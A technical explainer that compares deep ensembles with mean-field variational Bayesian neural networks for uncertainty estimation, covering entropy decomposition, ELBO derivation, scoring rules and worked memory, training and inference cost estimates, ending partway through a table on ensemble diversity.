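# Deep ensembles and variational Bayesian neural networks: cost, scalability and training difficulty

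## How the two methods turn a neural network into an uncertainty estimate

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and uses its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, to compute a probability for each possible answer. These probabilities are often too extreme. A network can assign 90% to a wrong answer, and nothing in its output distinguishes that case from the many in which 90% was about right. Deep ensembles and variational Bayesian neural networks both address this problem by averaging several predictions. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks that have the same design but start from different random weights and train separately. A variational Bayesian neural network (a variational network, for short) is a single network that stores a probability distribution for each weight instead of one fixed value. To make a prediction, the user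 draws several sets of weights from those distributions and averages the results.

### One photograph, three networks

Suppose a classifier sorts photographs of seedlings into wheat, barley and rye. It receives a photograph of barley under a greenhouse lamp whose colour did not appear in the training photographs, and assigns a probability of 0.90 to wheat. A user who acts on every prediction above 0.80 will act on this incorrect one.

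Now train two more networks of the same design on the same photographs, from other random starting weights. On ordinary pictures all three give much the same probabilities. On this one they might give the following (the numbers are invented):

| | Wheat | Barley | Rye | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.394 |
| Network 2 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.639 |
| Network 3 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 1.049 |
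| Average | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.055 |

Entropy, −Σ pₖ log pₖ, measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. With natural logarithms and three classes, it ranges from 0, when one class has all the probability, to log 3 = 1.099, when all three are equal. The entropy of the average is close to that maximum. The correct class, barley, only ties with wheat, but the average no longer gives a wrong class a high probability, so the user's 0.80 rule now holds the picture back.

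This worked because the three networks erred in different ways. Had all three put 0.90 on wheat, the average would have done so too.

Neural networks are known to make confident errors away from their training data. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, fitted an ordinary network to noisy points along a wavy curve. Where there were no points, its predicted spread shrank to zero and it followed a single extrapolation, although many others were possible. A variational network fitted to the same points gave intervals that widened away from the data. This is a single one-dimensional example, but a theoretical result supports it. Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023), in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks*, cite a 2019 result by Hein and colleagues on networks built from rectified linear units, a very common component. It shows that the network's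 confidence becomes arbitrarily high as a training input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers.

### Noise in the data and shortage of data

A second photograph is so blurred that no botanist could tell wheat from barley, and each of the three networks returns the probabilities 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20. The average and its entropy are the same as before, but no number of extra training pictures would settle this case, whereas more pictures taken under the greenhouse lamp would probably settle the first.

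The literature calls uncertainty from noise in the data aleatoric, and uncertainty from limited data epistemic. The usual way to separate them is an identity from information theory:

entropy of the average = average entropy of the members + mutual information

The last term measures disagreement, which is zero when all members give the same probabilities and grows as they diverge. For the greenhouse photograph the split is 1.055 = 0.694 + 0.361, and for the blurred one it is 1.055 = 1.055 + 0. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) uses the same definitions for predictions from ensemble members and from an approximate Bayesian method, so the split applies to both methods here.

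When the network predicts a number, variance replaces entropy as the measure of uncertainty. Each member outputs a mean and a variance, and the total variance is the mean of the members' variances (noise) plus the variance of their means (disagreement). If three members forecast 18, 20 and 25 degrees, each with a variance of 4, the noise part is 4 and the disagreement part is 8.7.

It is unsettled how far this split can be trusted. In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) stress that it is a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either kind depending on the model and its inputs. If the seedling classifier received a second, sharp image of each plant, the uncertainty from blur, previously "irreducible", would become reducible. They also report a criticism by Wimmer and colleagues that mutual information stays low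 when members give diffuse but different answers. For example, if three members return (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.2, 0.5), each favours a different class and their average is uniform, yet the mutual information is only 0.07.

*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) notes that mutual information does not reach its maximum under complete ignorance, and cites evidence that existing estimators do little better than chance when the data are noisy. *Structural Limits* cites studies in which the epistemic part shrinks as models grow, even though the training data are just as limited. Some researchers want to drop the two categories, while others, according to *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026), defend the distinction and blame the current mathematics. That paper derives the entropy split from the log loss, so a different loss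 would give a different split. The disagreement term's value in nats (the unit used with natural logarithms) is a poor measure of how much knowledge is missing, so it is more prudent to use the term to rank inputs and to test how good the ranking is on the task at hand.

### The weight posterior and the average over it

Three random starts gave three networks. Bayesian statistics offers a more principled account of which networks belong in the average and how much each should count. Write w for the full list of weights and D for the training data. The account needs three ingredients:

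- The prior p(w) is a probability distribution over weights, fixed before seeing any data. A common choice is a Gaussian centred on zero.
- The likelihood p(D | w) is the probability that a network with weights w gives to the training answers.
- The evidence p(D) = ∫ p(D | w) p(w) dw is the likelihood averaged over the prior.

Bayes' rule combines them into the weight posterior, the distribution over weights given the prior and the data:

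p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

The prediction for a new input x is then an average over every possible setting of the weights, each counting in proportion to its posterior probability:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Blundell and colleagues describe this predictive average as an ensemble of uncountably many networks. Ordinary training keeps only one of these networks, because it searches for the single w with the highest likelihood or, with a penalty on large weights, the highest posterior probability (weight decay corresponds to a Gaussian prior). It therefore discards the posterior's information about other plausible weights.

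Nobody can compute the average exactly for a network of practical size, because the likelihood contains the entire non-linear network and neither integral has a closed-form solution. Trying every combination of weight values is also infeasible. The largest digit classifier that Blundell and colleagues trained had 2.4 million weights, which is small by today's standards, but testing just two values for each weight would mean evaluating 2 to the power of 2.4 million networks. Sampling methods such as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) can approach the true posterior given enough steps, but Arbel and colleagues say HMC requires a prohibitive amount of computation. With large networks, it serves mainly as a reference for methods that need less computation.

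### Several trained networks or one learned distribution

A deep ensemble replaces the integral with a sum over M trained members, with weights w₁ to w_M:

p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/M) Σ p(y | x, wₘ)

Every member is trained on the whole training set, and the members differ because of their random starting weights and the random order of the data. They are not samples from the weight posterior, since training only drives each one towards a good fit, and their equal shares of 1/M do not come from Bayes' rule. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, presented the method as an alternative to Bayesian networks. They argued that Bayesian averaging assumes the true model is among the candidates and narrows down to the best one with more data, while an ensemble keeps combining models, which can be better if none of the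 candidates is true. Gillis and Trappenberg report a later, more Bayesian reading, in which the members land in separate regions of high posterior probability and so roughly approximate the predictive average. On either reading, the spread among five members is not guaranteed to match the spread of the posterior.

A variational network keeps closer to the Bayesian recipe. It replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q(w) that is easy to sample from, and training adjusts q until it resembles the posterior as closely as its form allows. For a prediction the user draws S weight samples, runs one forward pass (one evaluation of the network) with each, and averages:

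p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/S) Σ p(y | x, wₛ), with each wₛ drawn from q

Although the two formulas look alike, increasing M by one requires training another network, while increasing S by one requires only another forward pass. The extra pass adds no new information about the weights, because training has already fixed q. It only reduces the random error in the average over q.

The commonest choice for q is the mean-field Gaussian. Each weight wᵢ has its own mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ and is independent of all the others:

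q(w) = Π N(wᵢ; μᵢ, σᵢ²)

A weight sample is then μ + σ × ε, with a fresh standard normal number ε for every weight. The network stores two numbers per weight, μ and σ, instead of one. A Gaussian that also recorded how weights vary together would need a covariance for every pair, or nearly three trillion numbers for the 2.4-million-weight digit classifier. Treating the weights as independent makes the method practical, but it is also the assumption most likely to harm the results.

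### Where the ELBO comes from

Training q to resemble the posterior sounds circular, because nobody can evaluate the posterior. A short derivation shows the way round. Bayes' rule, rearranged, gives p(D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(w | D) for every w. Take logarithms and average both sides over weights drawn from q. The left side does not involve w, so it stays as it is:

log p(D) = E_q[ log p(D | w) + log p(w) − log p(w | D) ]

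Now add and subtract log q(w) inside the bracket, and group the terms:

log p(D) = E_q[ log p(D | w) + log p(w) − log q(w) ] + E_q[ log q(w) − log p(w | D) ]

The second expectation is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from q to the posterior, a measure of mismatch that is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The first is therefore never larger than log p(D), the log of the evidence, hence its name: the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Thus

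log p(D) = ELBO + KL(q ‖ posterior)

and, after collecting the terms of the first expectation,

ELBO = E_q[ log p(D | w) ] − KL(q ‖ prior)

Since log p(D) does not depend on q, any increase in the ELBO reduces the mismatch between q and the posterior by the same amount. Both parts of the ELBO can be computed or estimated. The first measures how well sampled weights fit the data, and the second, the KL term, measures how far q has moved from the prior. In large networks, how strongly to weight the KL term relative to the data fit becomes a practical problem.

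To illustrate the identity, suppose a model has one weight with two possible values, equally likely under the prior. The data have probability 0.8 under the first value and 0.2 under the second. The evidence is then 0.5, its log is −0.693, and the posterior probabilities of the two values are 0.8 and 0.2. If q assigns 0.5 to each value, the ELBO is −0.916 and the divergence from the posterior is 0.223, which add up to the log evidence of −0.693. Changing q to 0.8 and 0.2 reduces the divergence to zero and raises the ELBO to −0.693.

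In a real network the gap never closes, because a mean-field Gaussian cannot match the shape of the posterior. The size of the gap is also unknown, because training computes the ELBO but not log p(D), so the final ELBO cannot be used to judge how good the approximation is. In the direction used here, the divergence heavily penalizes q for putting probability where the posterior has almost none, but only mildly for leaving out regions that the posterior covers. As a result, variational methods tend to underestimate uncertainty. Blundell and colleagues acknowledge this known tendency, though they did not see it do harm in their own experiments.

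For a mean-field Gaussian and a Gaussian prior with mean zero and standard deviation s, the KL term is a sum over weights of

log(s/σᵢ) + (σᵢ² + μᵢ²)/(2s²) − 1/2

The KL divergence is zero for a weight whose distribution is still the prior. Under a prior with s = 1, it is 1.93 nats for a weight with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1. The objective penalizes narrow distributions, so a weight keeps one only if the improvement in fit outweighs the penalty.

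### Scoring an uncertainty estimate

Datasets do not include the correct uncertainty for each input, so researchers evaluate uncertainty estimates by comparing predicted probabilities with the true answers on held-out data. Three scores are most common, and lower is better for all of them.

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the negative log of the probability given to the true answer, averaged over examples. On the greenhouse photograph, network 1 has an NLL of −log 0.05 = 3.00, and the three networks' averaged prediction has an NLL of 0.92. Because −log is convex, the NLL of an averaged prediction can never exceed the mean of the members' NLLs, which is 1.42 here. It can exceed the NLL of the best member, and network 2's is only 0.22.

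The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and a vector with 1 for the true answer and 0 elsewhere. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues divide this sum by the number of classes, which gives 0.57 for network 1 and 0.19 for the average. Others don't divide, so Brier scores from different papers may not be directly comparable.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The evaluator sorts predictions into bins by the probability the model gives its top class, finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct predictions, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. For example, if average confidence in a bin is 70% and 70% of its predictions are correct, the gap is zero.

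NLL and the Brier score are proper scoring rules, which means that on average no prediction scores better than the true probabilities. ECE is not a proper scoring rule. As Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, a model that ignores its input and always returns the overall frequency of each class is perfectly calibrated, so its ECE is zero. Suppose half of all seedlings are barley, 30% are wheat and 20% are rye. The first classifier below returns those frequencies for every photograph. The second always assigns a probability of 0.90 to the correct class and 0.05 to each of the others.

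| Classifier | Accuracy | NLL | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class frequencies for every input | 50% | 1.03 | 0.207 | 0 |
| 0.90 on the right class every time | 100% | 0.11 | 0.005 | 0.10 |

The useless classifier scores better on ECE. The score also depends on how the evaluator chooses the bins. ECE is easy to interpret, so it is worth reporting, but only alongside a proper score.

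Ovadia and colleagues also list weaknesses of the proper scores. NLL can overemphasize very small probabilities. For example, a single true answer with a predicted probability of one in a million adds 13.8 to the sum. The Brier score is barely sensitive to differences among rare events. If the probability of the true answer falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, NLL doubles from 4.6 to 9.2, while the squared error for that class rises only from 0.98 to 1.00. When the two scores rank two models differently, a few extreme predictions are the first thing to look for. All three scores describe only the data they are computed on. Ovadia and colleagues found that good calibration on data resembling the training set did not guarantee good calibration under dataset shift, where the data a model receives in use differ from its training data.

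### Origins

The variational method is more than twenty years older than deep ensembles, and its first purpose was to prevent overfitting. In 1993 Hinton and van Camp, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, proposed training a "cloud" of weight vectors with one mean and one variance per weight. They imagined a sender who must transmit a network's weights and its errors in as few bits as possible. Less precise weights take fewer bits to send but increase the errors, and the total description length is the ELBO with its sign reversed. They tested the idea on a prediction task with 105 training molecules and a network of 521 weights. With their method, the squared error was 0.286 times that of guessing the mean, compared with 0.317 for carefully tuned weight decay and 0.967 with no penalty. Their exact calculation worked only for networks with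 one hidden layer and linear outputs.

That restriction limited the method's use. In *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks* (2011), Alex Graves noted that variational inference had not been widely used in eighteen years, and blamed the difficulty of solving the integrals by hand. He estimated the integrals by sampling weights from q, which works for almost any network. On a speech recognition task, his network of about 140,000 weights reached a phoneme error rate of 23.8%, compared with 27.1% for ordinary training. For prediction, though, he suggested using only the most probable weights under q, which discards the uncertainty represented by q.

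Blundell and colleagues introduced the modern version, Bayes by Backprop, in 2015. They used ordinary backpropagation to obtain unbiased gradients for both the means and the standard deviations, and they used the learned uncertainty in predictions and decisions. On handwritten digits, their largest network had an error rate of 1.32% with a specially shaped prior, close to the 1.36% achieved with dropout, a standard defence against overfitting that switches off units at random during training. With a plain Gaussian prior, the error rate was 2.04%, worse than the 1.88% of the same network with no regularisation.

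Deep ensembles followed within two years, with Charles Blundell again a co-author. Competition entrants already commonly averaged several networks to gain accuracy. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed using the average as an uncertainty estimate, and in their experiments it did as well as approximate Bayesian methods or better. Their objections to Bayesian networks were largely practical: they are harder to implement and slower to train, and the quality of their uncertainty depends on the approximation and on whether the prior is right. To train an ensemble of M networks, an engineer only needs to run existing training code M times.

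## Estimating memory, training and prediction costs

Before training, an engineer can estimate how much memory and compute either method will need from the size of the network, the number of members M or weight samples S, and the compute used by one ordinary training run. The table of compute and storage requirements in an appendix to the 2019 comparison by Ovadia and colleagues is a good starting point. In that table, m stands for either the arithmetic in one full network's forward pass or the space its weights occupy, and k stands for the number of replications.

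| Method | Computation per input | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| One network | m | m |
| Deep ensemble | mk | mk |
| Variational network | mk | 2m |

An ensemble stores k complete networks of m parameters each and runs every input through all of them, so its storage and prediction compute are both mk. A mean-field Gaussian stores 2m parameters however many samples the user later draws, but each sample needs its own forward pass. A mean-field variational network therefore needs as much storage as a two-member ensemble and less than any larger one.

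The 2m entry holds only for the mean-field Gaussian. In *Ensemble Model Patching*, Chang, Yao and colleagues (2019) counted the parameters of several variational methods on ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier. The mean-field Gaussian raised the count from 11.7 million to 23.4 million. A more flexible distribution, built from learned transformations called normalizing flows, raised it to 3.5 billion.

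The letter k means M for an ensemble and S for a variational network, and the two are rarely equal. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Ovadia and colleagues used 10 ensemble members but 128 weight samples, so by their table a variational prediction takes 12.8 times as much computation as an ensemble prediction. The table also covers training, where k for a variational network is the number of weight samples per training step, often just one.

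Ovadia and colleagues also assume that drawing a weight sample takes no computation, and that the user can regenerate a sample from its random seed instead of storing it. The accuracy of the first assumption depends on the architecture. A convolutional layer applies each weight at many positions in an image, so applying the weights takes far more computation than drawing them. A fully connected layer uses each weight once per input, so for a single input, drawing the weights can take as much computation as applying them. Using the same weight sample for many inputs reduces the computation per input spent on drawing weights.

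The table leaves out three things that often determine which method needs fewer resources: the number of training steps, the number of tuning runs, and the memory that training needs beyond the weights.

### Storage and training memory for a ResNet-50

ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, has 25.6 million weights. Each weight takes 4 bytes as a 32-bit number, so one network takes 102 MB, an ensemble of five takes 512 MB and a mean-field Gaussian takes 205 MB.

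Training needs more memory than storing the parameters alone. Adam, a standard optimiser, stores two running averages for every parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square. Together with the parameter and its gradient, that makes four numbers per parameter.

| | One ensemble member | Mean-field Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 102 MB | 205 MB |
| Gradients | 102 MB | 205 MB |
| Adam's two averages | 205 MB | 410 MB |
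| Total | 410 MB | 819 MB |

The variational network now needs more memory than the ensemble if the ensemble's members are trained one after another. Training them this way takes at most 410 MB at a time, whatever M is, while the variational network needs twice that. Training all five members at once on the same device would take 2,048 MB. The variational network also needs temporary space for the sampled weights and for the random numbers used to generate them, which are needed again to compute the gradient of each standard deviation. Keeping both adds 205 MB and brings the total to 1,024 MB.

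These totals omit activations, the intermediate outputs of each layer, which training must keep until it has computed the gradients. Suppose they take 100 MB per image. A batch of 64 images then adds 6.4 GB to either method, bringing the total to 6.8 GB for the ensemble member and 7.4 GB for the variational network, a difference of only 9%. Processing two weight samples at the same time would add much more memory, because it would double the activations to 12.8 GB.

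Activations can make small memory differences between methods impossible to measure. *Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate* (2026) reports no peak memory for its fine-tuning runs for this reason. The two Bayesian output layers it compares differ by less than 2 MB, while switching between two of PyTorch's memory statistics changes the reading by several gigabytes. Comparisons of peak memory should therefore use the same framework and the same statistic for both methods.

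Chang and colleagues saw the doubled parameter count as a serious obstacle. They estimated from data on 1,599 graphics processors (GPUs) that memory capacity doubles about every 3.2 years. Doubling a network's parameters would therefore mean using designs up to three years behind the state of the art. Their argument counts only parameters, so it overstates the penalty for a convolutional network whose activations fill most of the memory. It is stronger for models whose weights take up most of the memory. For a network with 7 billion weights, storing four numbers per parameter takes 112 GB for ordinary training and 224 GB for a mean-field Gaussian.

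### Prediction cost and latency

Gillis and Trappenberg describe five members as a common choice. Suppose one forward pass takes 10 milliseconds on the available device. The table compares five members with three choices of S, first when one device runs the passes in sequence and then when five identical devices share them.

| | Forward passes | One device | Five devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| M = 5 | 5 | 50 ms | 10 ms |
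| S = 5 | 5 | 50 ms | 10 ms |
| S = 64 | 64 | 640 ms | 130 ms |
| S = 128 | 128 | 1,280 ms | 260 ms |

Forward passes can run in parallel because they don't depend on each other's results. With enough hardware, latency (the wait for a prediction) falls to the time of the slowest pass plus a little for averaging. The total arithmetic stays the same, and the energy use stays roughly the same. On a single device, running passes in parallel helps only if one pass leaves part of the device idle, as often happens when processing one image at a time. If a large batch already keeps a GPU busy, running passes in parallel saves almost no time.

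Memory also limits how ensemble members can be arranged across GPUs. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) describes either holding all members in one GPU's memory or distributing them across several GPUs for speed. With one ResNet-50 member per GPU, each GPU holds 102 MB. A variational version needs its means and standard deviations on every GPU, which takes 205 MB per GPU.

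A user can also draw the weight samples once and store them. This avoids resampling for each prediction and makes repeated predictions identical, but it loses the storage advantage. Five stored samples of a ResNet-50 take 512 MB, the same as five ensemble members, and 128 samples take 13.1 GB.

The choice of S therefore has a large effect on the amount of computation, and it depends on what the user wants from the samples. On CIFAR-10 images with increasing blur, Ovadia and colleagues found that more samples improved the variational network's Brier score, with diminishing returns beyond five. That supports a small S when only the averaged probabilities matter. In *Accelerated Execution of Bayesian Neural Networks using a Single Probabilistic Forward Pass*, Klein, Selker and colleagues (2025) found that mutual information, the disagreement term, needed many more samples to stabilize, and they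 treated 30 as the lower end of the useful range.

With one sample, there is no other prediction to disagree with, so the estimated mutual information is zero for every input. On average, the estimate rises towards its true value as the number of samples, S, grows. The average entropy of the individual predictions does not have this bias, and it remained stable as S changed in the experiments by Klein and colleagues.

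### Why training cost is not simply M against 1

The usual estimate for training an ensemble of M networks is M times the training time of one network (*Noisy Deep Ensemble*, 2025). This is close in practice but not exact. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026), one ResNet-18 took 15 minutes to train on CIFAR-10, and a four-member ensemble took 75 minutes, five times as long. Those times include evaluation on the validation and test sets, so an estimate should include some margin for evaluation.

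Extra GPUs also reduce the elapsed time for training an ensemble. *Enhanced accuracy through ensembling of randomly initialized auto-regressive models for time-dependent PDEs* (2025) reports about 4.5 hours of GPU training per model, on machines with four GPUs each. If each model occupies one GPU, four members finish in 4.5 hours on one machine. Five take 9 hours, because the fifth must wait for a free GPU, and use 22.5 GPU-hours. Members train independently, so they can also run on separate machines or on different days. A variational run can use several GPUs too, but they must combine their gradients at every step.

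It is tempting to count variational training as one run against M. The comparison has to include three further quantities:

- c is the cost of a variational training step divided by the cost of an ordinary one.
- e is the number of epochs (passes through the training data) divided by the number that ordinary training needs.
- T is the number of extra tuning trials, each of which takes a fraction f of a full run.

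The variational total, in units of one ordinary run, is then

c × e × (1 + f × T)

and an ensemble that reuses the settings of an existing network costs M.

According to *Variational Deep Learning via Implicit Regularization* (2025), the step cost c depends mainly on the number of weight samples per step and the form of the weight distribution. For each sample, the forward and backward passes take the same compute as in an ordinary network, apart from the work on the extra parameters. With one sample per step, c can therefore be close to 1. With two samples, or a gradient estimator that evaluates each layer twice, it is about 2.

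Counting only arithmetic operations can underestimate c. Klein (2025), in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, profiled variational training of small fully connected networks on a 16-core server processor. In every configuration, moving data to and from memory limited speed more than calculation did. Doubling the parameters adds data to move even where it adds little arithmetic. The safest way to find c is to time a few hundred steps of each kind on the training hardware.

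The number of epochs is harder to predict, because random weights make the gradients noisier, which can require more steps. If each step takes twice as much compute and training takes twice as many epochs, one variational run uses as much compute as 2 × 2 = 4 ordinary runs, the same as a four-member ensemble. That is still one run less than a five-member ensemble, but only if the first attempt works.

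| Case | c | e | Extra trials (f = 0.1) | Cost in ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps and epochs as in ordinary training | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Double both, no tuning | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Double both, some tuning | 2 | 2 | 20 | 12 |
| Double both, heavy tuning | 2 | 2 | 110 | 48 |

Newer methods such as IVON, an optimiser for mean-field Gaussians with updates close to Adam's, aim for the first case. The last case takes its number of trials from Klein and colleagues, who trained a variational ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They first trained an ordinary network for 400 epochs to provide the starting means, then searched for good settings in two rounds of 56 and 54 trials. CINIC-10, a more varied dataset of similar images, took another 42 trials, even though the earlier work had narrowed the search ranges. They judged that variational training on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million images, would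 take too much computation.

Ordinary networks need tuning too, so a fair comparison includes tuning for both methods. Ovadia and colleagues tuned every method in their study except on ImageNet. If each method needs 20 trials of a tenth of a run, five members take 5 + 2 = 7 ordinary runs, against 12 for the variational network in the third case. But many engineers already have a well-tuned network when they start considering uncertainty, and an ensemble can use its settings unchanged. Klein judges that ensembles typically take less computation to train than variational networks. By the formula, this is true when variational training needs much tuning, but not when c and e are near 1 and known settings carry over.

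Repeated training can also spread out the compute used for tuning. In the heavy-tuning case, the search accounts for 44 of the 48 runs. Each later retraining with the same settings takes 4 runs, compared with 5 for the ensemble, so the two methods' total compute is equal after 44 trainings, provided the settings still suit the new data.

For a busy service, the extra computation for prediction soon exceeds such savings. Ovadia and colleagues trained their ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 90 epochs, or about 115 million images. Training on each image takes roughly as much arithmetic as three forward passes, so the whole run equals about 346 million passes. A service that classifies a million images a day makes 5 million passes with a five-member ensemble and 64 million with 64 weight samples. The difference of 59 million passes a day cancels the saving of one training run in about six days.

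### Measurements on embedded processors

Klein timed ensembles on the ARM Cortex-A72 and A76, processor cores found in phones and small computer boards. The test network was LeNet-5, a small convolutional network for recognising digits, and it processed 128 images at a time. The TVM compiler translated each model into code tuned for the chip. On the A72, one network took 8.17 milliseconds per batch and a ten-member ensemble took 81.69. On the faster A76, the times were 2.55 and 25.49 milliseconds. The ensemble took almost exactly ten times as long on both cores, as expected if its members ran in sequence. Tuning the code mattered almost as much as the number of members, since the single network took 59.43 milliseconds on the A72 without it.

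In a paper that extends a chapter of the thesis, Klein and colleagues ran a variational ResNet-18 with 30 weight samples on the same A72. The times below are for a whole batch.

| Images per batch | One tuned network | Variational network, S = 30 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.035 s | 29.1 s | 831 |
| 10 | 0.349 s | 42.0 s | 120 |
| 100 | 3.507 s | 155.1 s | 44 |

According to the cost table, the ratio should be 30 in every row. Much of the excess comes from software, because the variational network ran in Pyro, a Python library for probabilistic models, while the ordinary one had been compiled and tuned with TVM. Sampling adds further overhead. Both overheads are incurred mainly once per call, so larger batches spread them over more images and the ratio approaches 30. The pattern is clearer in a small fully connected network, whose variational version took 598 milliseconds for one image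 and only 775 for a hundred.

These figures therefore show what speed a user can expect from a standard library on a small processor, especially in applications that must handle images one at a time, but they are little help in estimating how fast a well-compiled variational network could be. Five ResNet-18 members, run in sequence as tuned code, would take about 0.18 seconds per image.

Whether an ensemble is practical on such devices depends on how much memory the device has. Klein and colleagues consider ensembles impractical there because of the memory needed for several sets of weights. Five ResNet-18 networks with 11.17 million weights each take 223 MB, which fits on a board with a gigabyte or more of memory but may not fit beside other programs on a smaller one. The mean-field Gaussian would take 89 MB.

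To avoid slow sampling, they use a probabilistic forward pass, which assumes that activations as well as weights are Gaussian and computes the means and variances layer by layer in a single pass. Compiled with TVM, it took 0.763 seconds for one image with ResNet-18 on the A72, about 38 times faster than sampling in Pyro. Across processors and batch sizes, it was on average 15.7 times slower than the ordinary ResNet-18, so it would take longer than running ten ensemble members in sequence. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 91.2%, close to the sampled network's 91.5%, but on CINIC-10 it was only 63.9%, compared with 81.5%.

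## Training a deep ensemble and choosing its size

An engineer with working training code can build a deep ensemble with few changes to it. The recipe of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues has five steps:

1. Use a proper scoring rule as the training loss. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, is the NLL under another name, so most classifiers need no change. A regression network needs a second output.
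2. Give each of the M networks its own random starting weights. The recommended default is M = 5.
3. Train every network on the whole training set, with a different random order of examples for each.
4. Optionally, add adversarial examples, which are training inputs shifted slightly in the direction that most increases the loss. The recommended shift is 1% of each input's range.
5. Average the M predictions with equal weights.

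Step 3 differs from bagging, an older way of making ensemble members differ by training each one on a random resample of the data. A resample of the usual size contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and bagging made results worse in the paper's experiments. Adversarial training roughly doubles the computation per training step. It improved results on handwritten digits at every ensemble size M, but on photographs of house numbers the benefit shrank as M grew, and on regression tasks it made no significant difference. It is reasonable to leave adversarial training out at first.

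### Regression with a mean and a variance

An ordinary regression network outputs one number and minimises squared error, which gives no estimate of how large its errors are. In the ensemble recipe, each network outputs a mean μ and a variance σ², and its loss for a true value y is, up to a constant,

½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

A larger variance reduces the second term but increases the first. For a given squared error, the loss is lowest when σ² equals that error, so training pushes the variance output towards the typical squared error for similar inputs. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues keep the variance positive by passing the raw output through the function log(1 + eˣ) and adding a small constant such as 0.000001.

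The average of M Gaussian predictions is a mixture, whose mean and variance are

μ* = (1/M) Σ μₘ

σ*² = (1/M) Σ (σₘ² + μₘ²) − μ*²

Suppose three members predict the height of a seedling in centimetres (the numbers are invented):

| | Mean | Variance | Variance + mean² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 10 | 1 | 101 |
| Member 2 | 12 | 4 | 148 |
| Member 3 | 17 | 4 | 293 |
| Average | 13 | 3 | 180.67 |

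The mixture has mean 13 cm and variance 180.67 − 169 = 11.67, of which 3 is the members' average noise variance and 8.67 comes from disagreement between their means. For convenience, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues replace the mixture with a single Gaussian that has the same mean and variance. In this example, the Gaussian's 95% interval runs from 6.3 to 19.7 cm. Member 1's own interval, 8.0 to 12.0 cm, would have missed a seedling that turned out to be 15 cm tall.

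### The original experiments

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested the recipe on ten regression datasets, using ensembles of five networks, each with one hidden layer of 50 or 100 units. They compared it with published results for two approximate Bayesian methods. One was Monte Carlo dropout, which leaves dropout on at prediction time and averages several random passes. They did not include variational networks because both of these methods had already outperformed them on the same datasets.

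The ensemble had a lower average NLL than Monte Carlo dropout on eight of the ten datasets, though some differences were well within the error bars. For four of the datasets, the table also separates the effect of the variance output from that of averaging. (With continuous outcomes, NLL can be negative.)

| Dataset | Five networks, squared error only | One network with variance output | Five networks with variance output | Monte Carlo dropout |
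|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 17.28 | 2.55 | 2.41 | 2.46 |
| Concrete | 16.07 | 3.22 | 3.06 | 3.04 |
| Energy | 9.54 | 1.61 | 1.38 | 1.99 |
| Kin8nm | 2.12 | −1.11 | −1.20 | −0.95 |

Most of the improvement comes from the variance output, and averaging adds a further 0.1 to 0.2. Training five ordinary regression networks and using only the spread of their predictions therefore omits the more important part of the method. On a dataset of songs and their release years, 80% intervals built from that spread alone contained only 20% of the true values. However, mean predictions were sometimes less accurate with the variance output. On the Energy data, the root mean squared error was 2.09 with it and 1.61 for the five squared-error networks.

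"Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation Using Deep Ensembles" describes a classification experiment in which networks trained on handwritten digits were tested on a mixture of digits and letters. As M grew, the entropy of the ensemble's predictions on letters rose much faster than that of Monte Carlo dropout, which still gave some letters near-certain digit labels. Increasing M brought a similar improvement in an ImageNet classifier trained only on dogs and then given pictures of other things.

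### Why random starting weights are enough

Ensemble members can learn different functions even though they all see the same data and minimise the same loss. In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) found that separately started image classifiers disagreed on many more images than checkpoints from a single training run did. The weight vectors of the separately started networks were also almost perpendicular to one another, but this is weak evidence that the networks learned different functions, because swapping two hidden units changes the weights without changing the function.

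They then tried to obtain variety with less computation by sampling weights around one trained solution. The table shows how much five networks trained on CIFAR-10 disagreed on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the CIFAR-10 classes. Disagreement is the sum of the KL divergences from each network's prediction to the average prediction.

| Source of the five networks | Disagreement |
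|---|---|
| Separate random starts | 0.384 |
| Random directions from one solution | 0.155 |
| One training run | 0.153 |
| Gaussian with five directions of correlation | 0.087 |
| Gaussian with independent weights | 0.034 |

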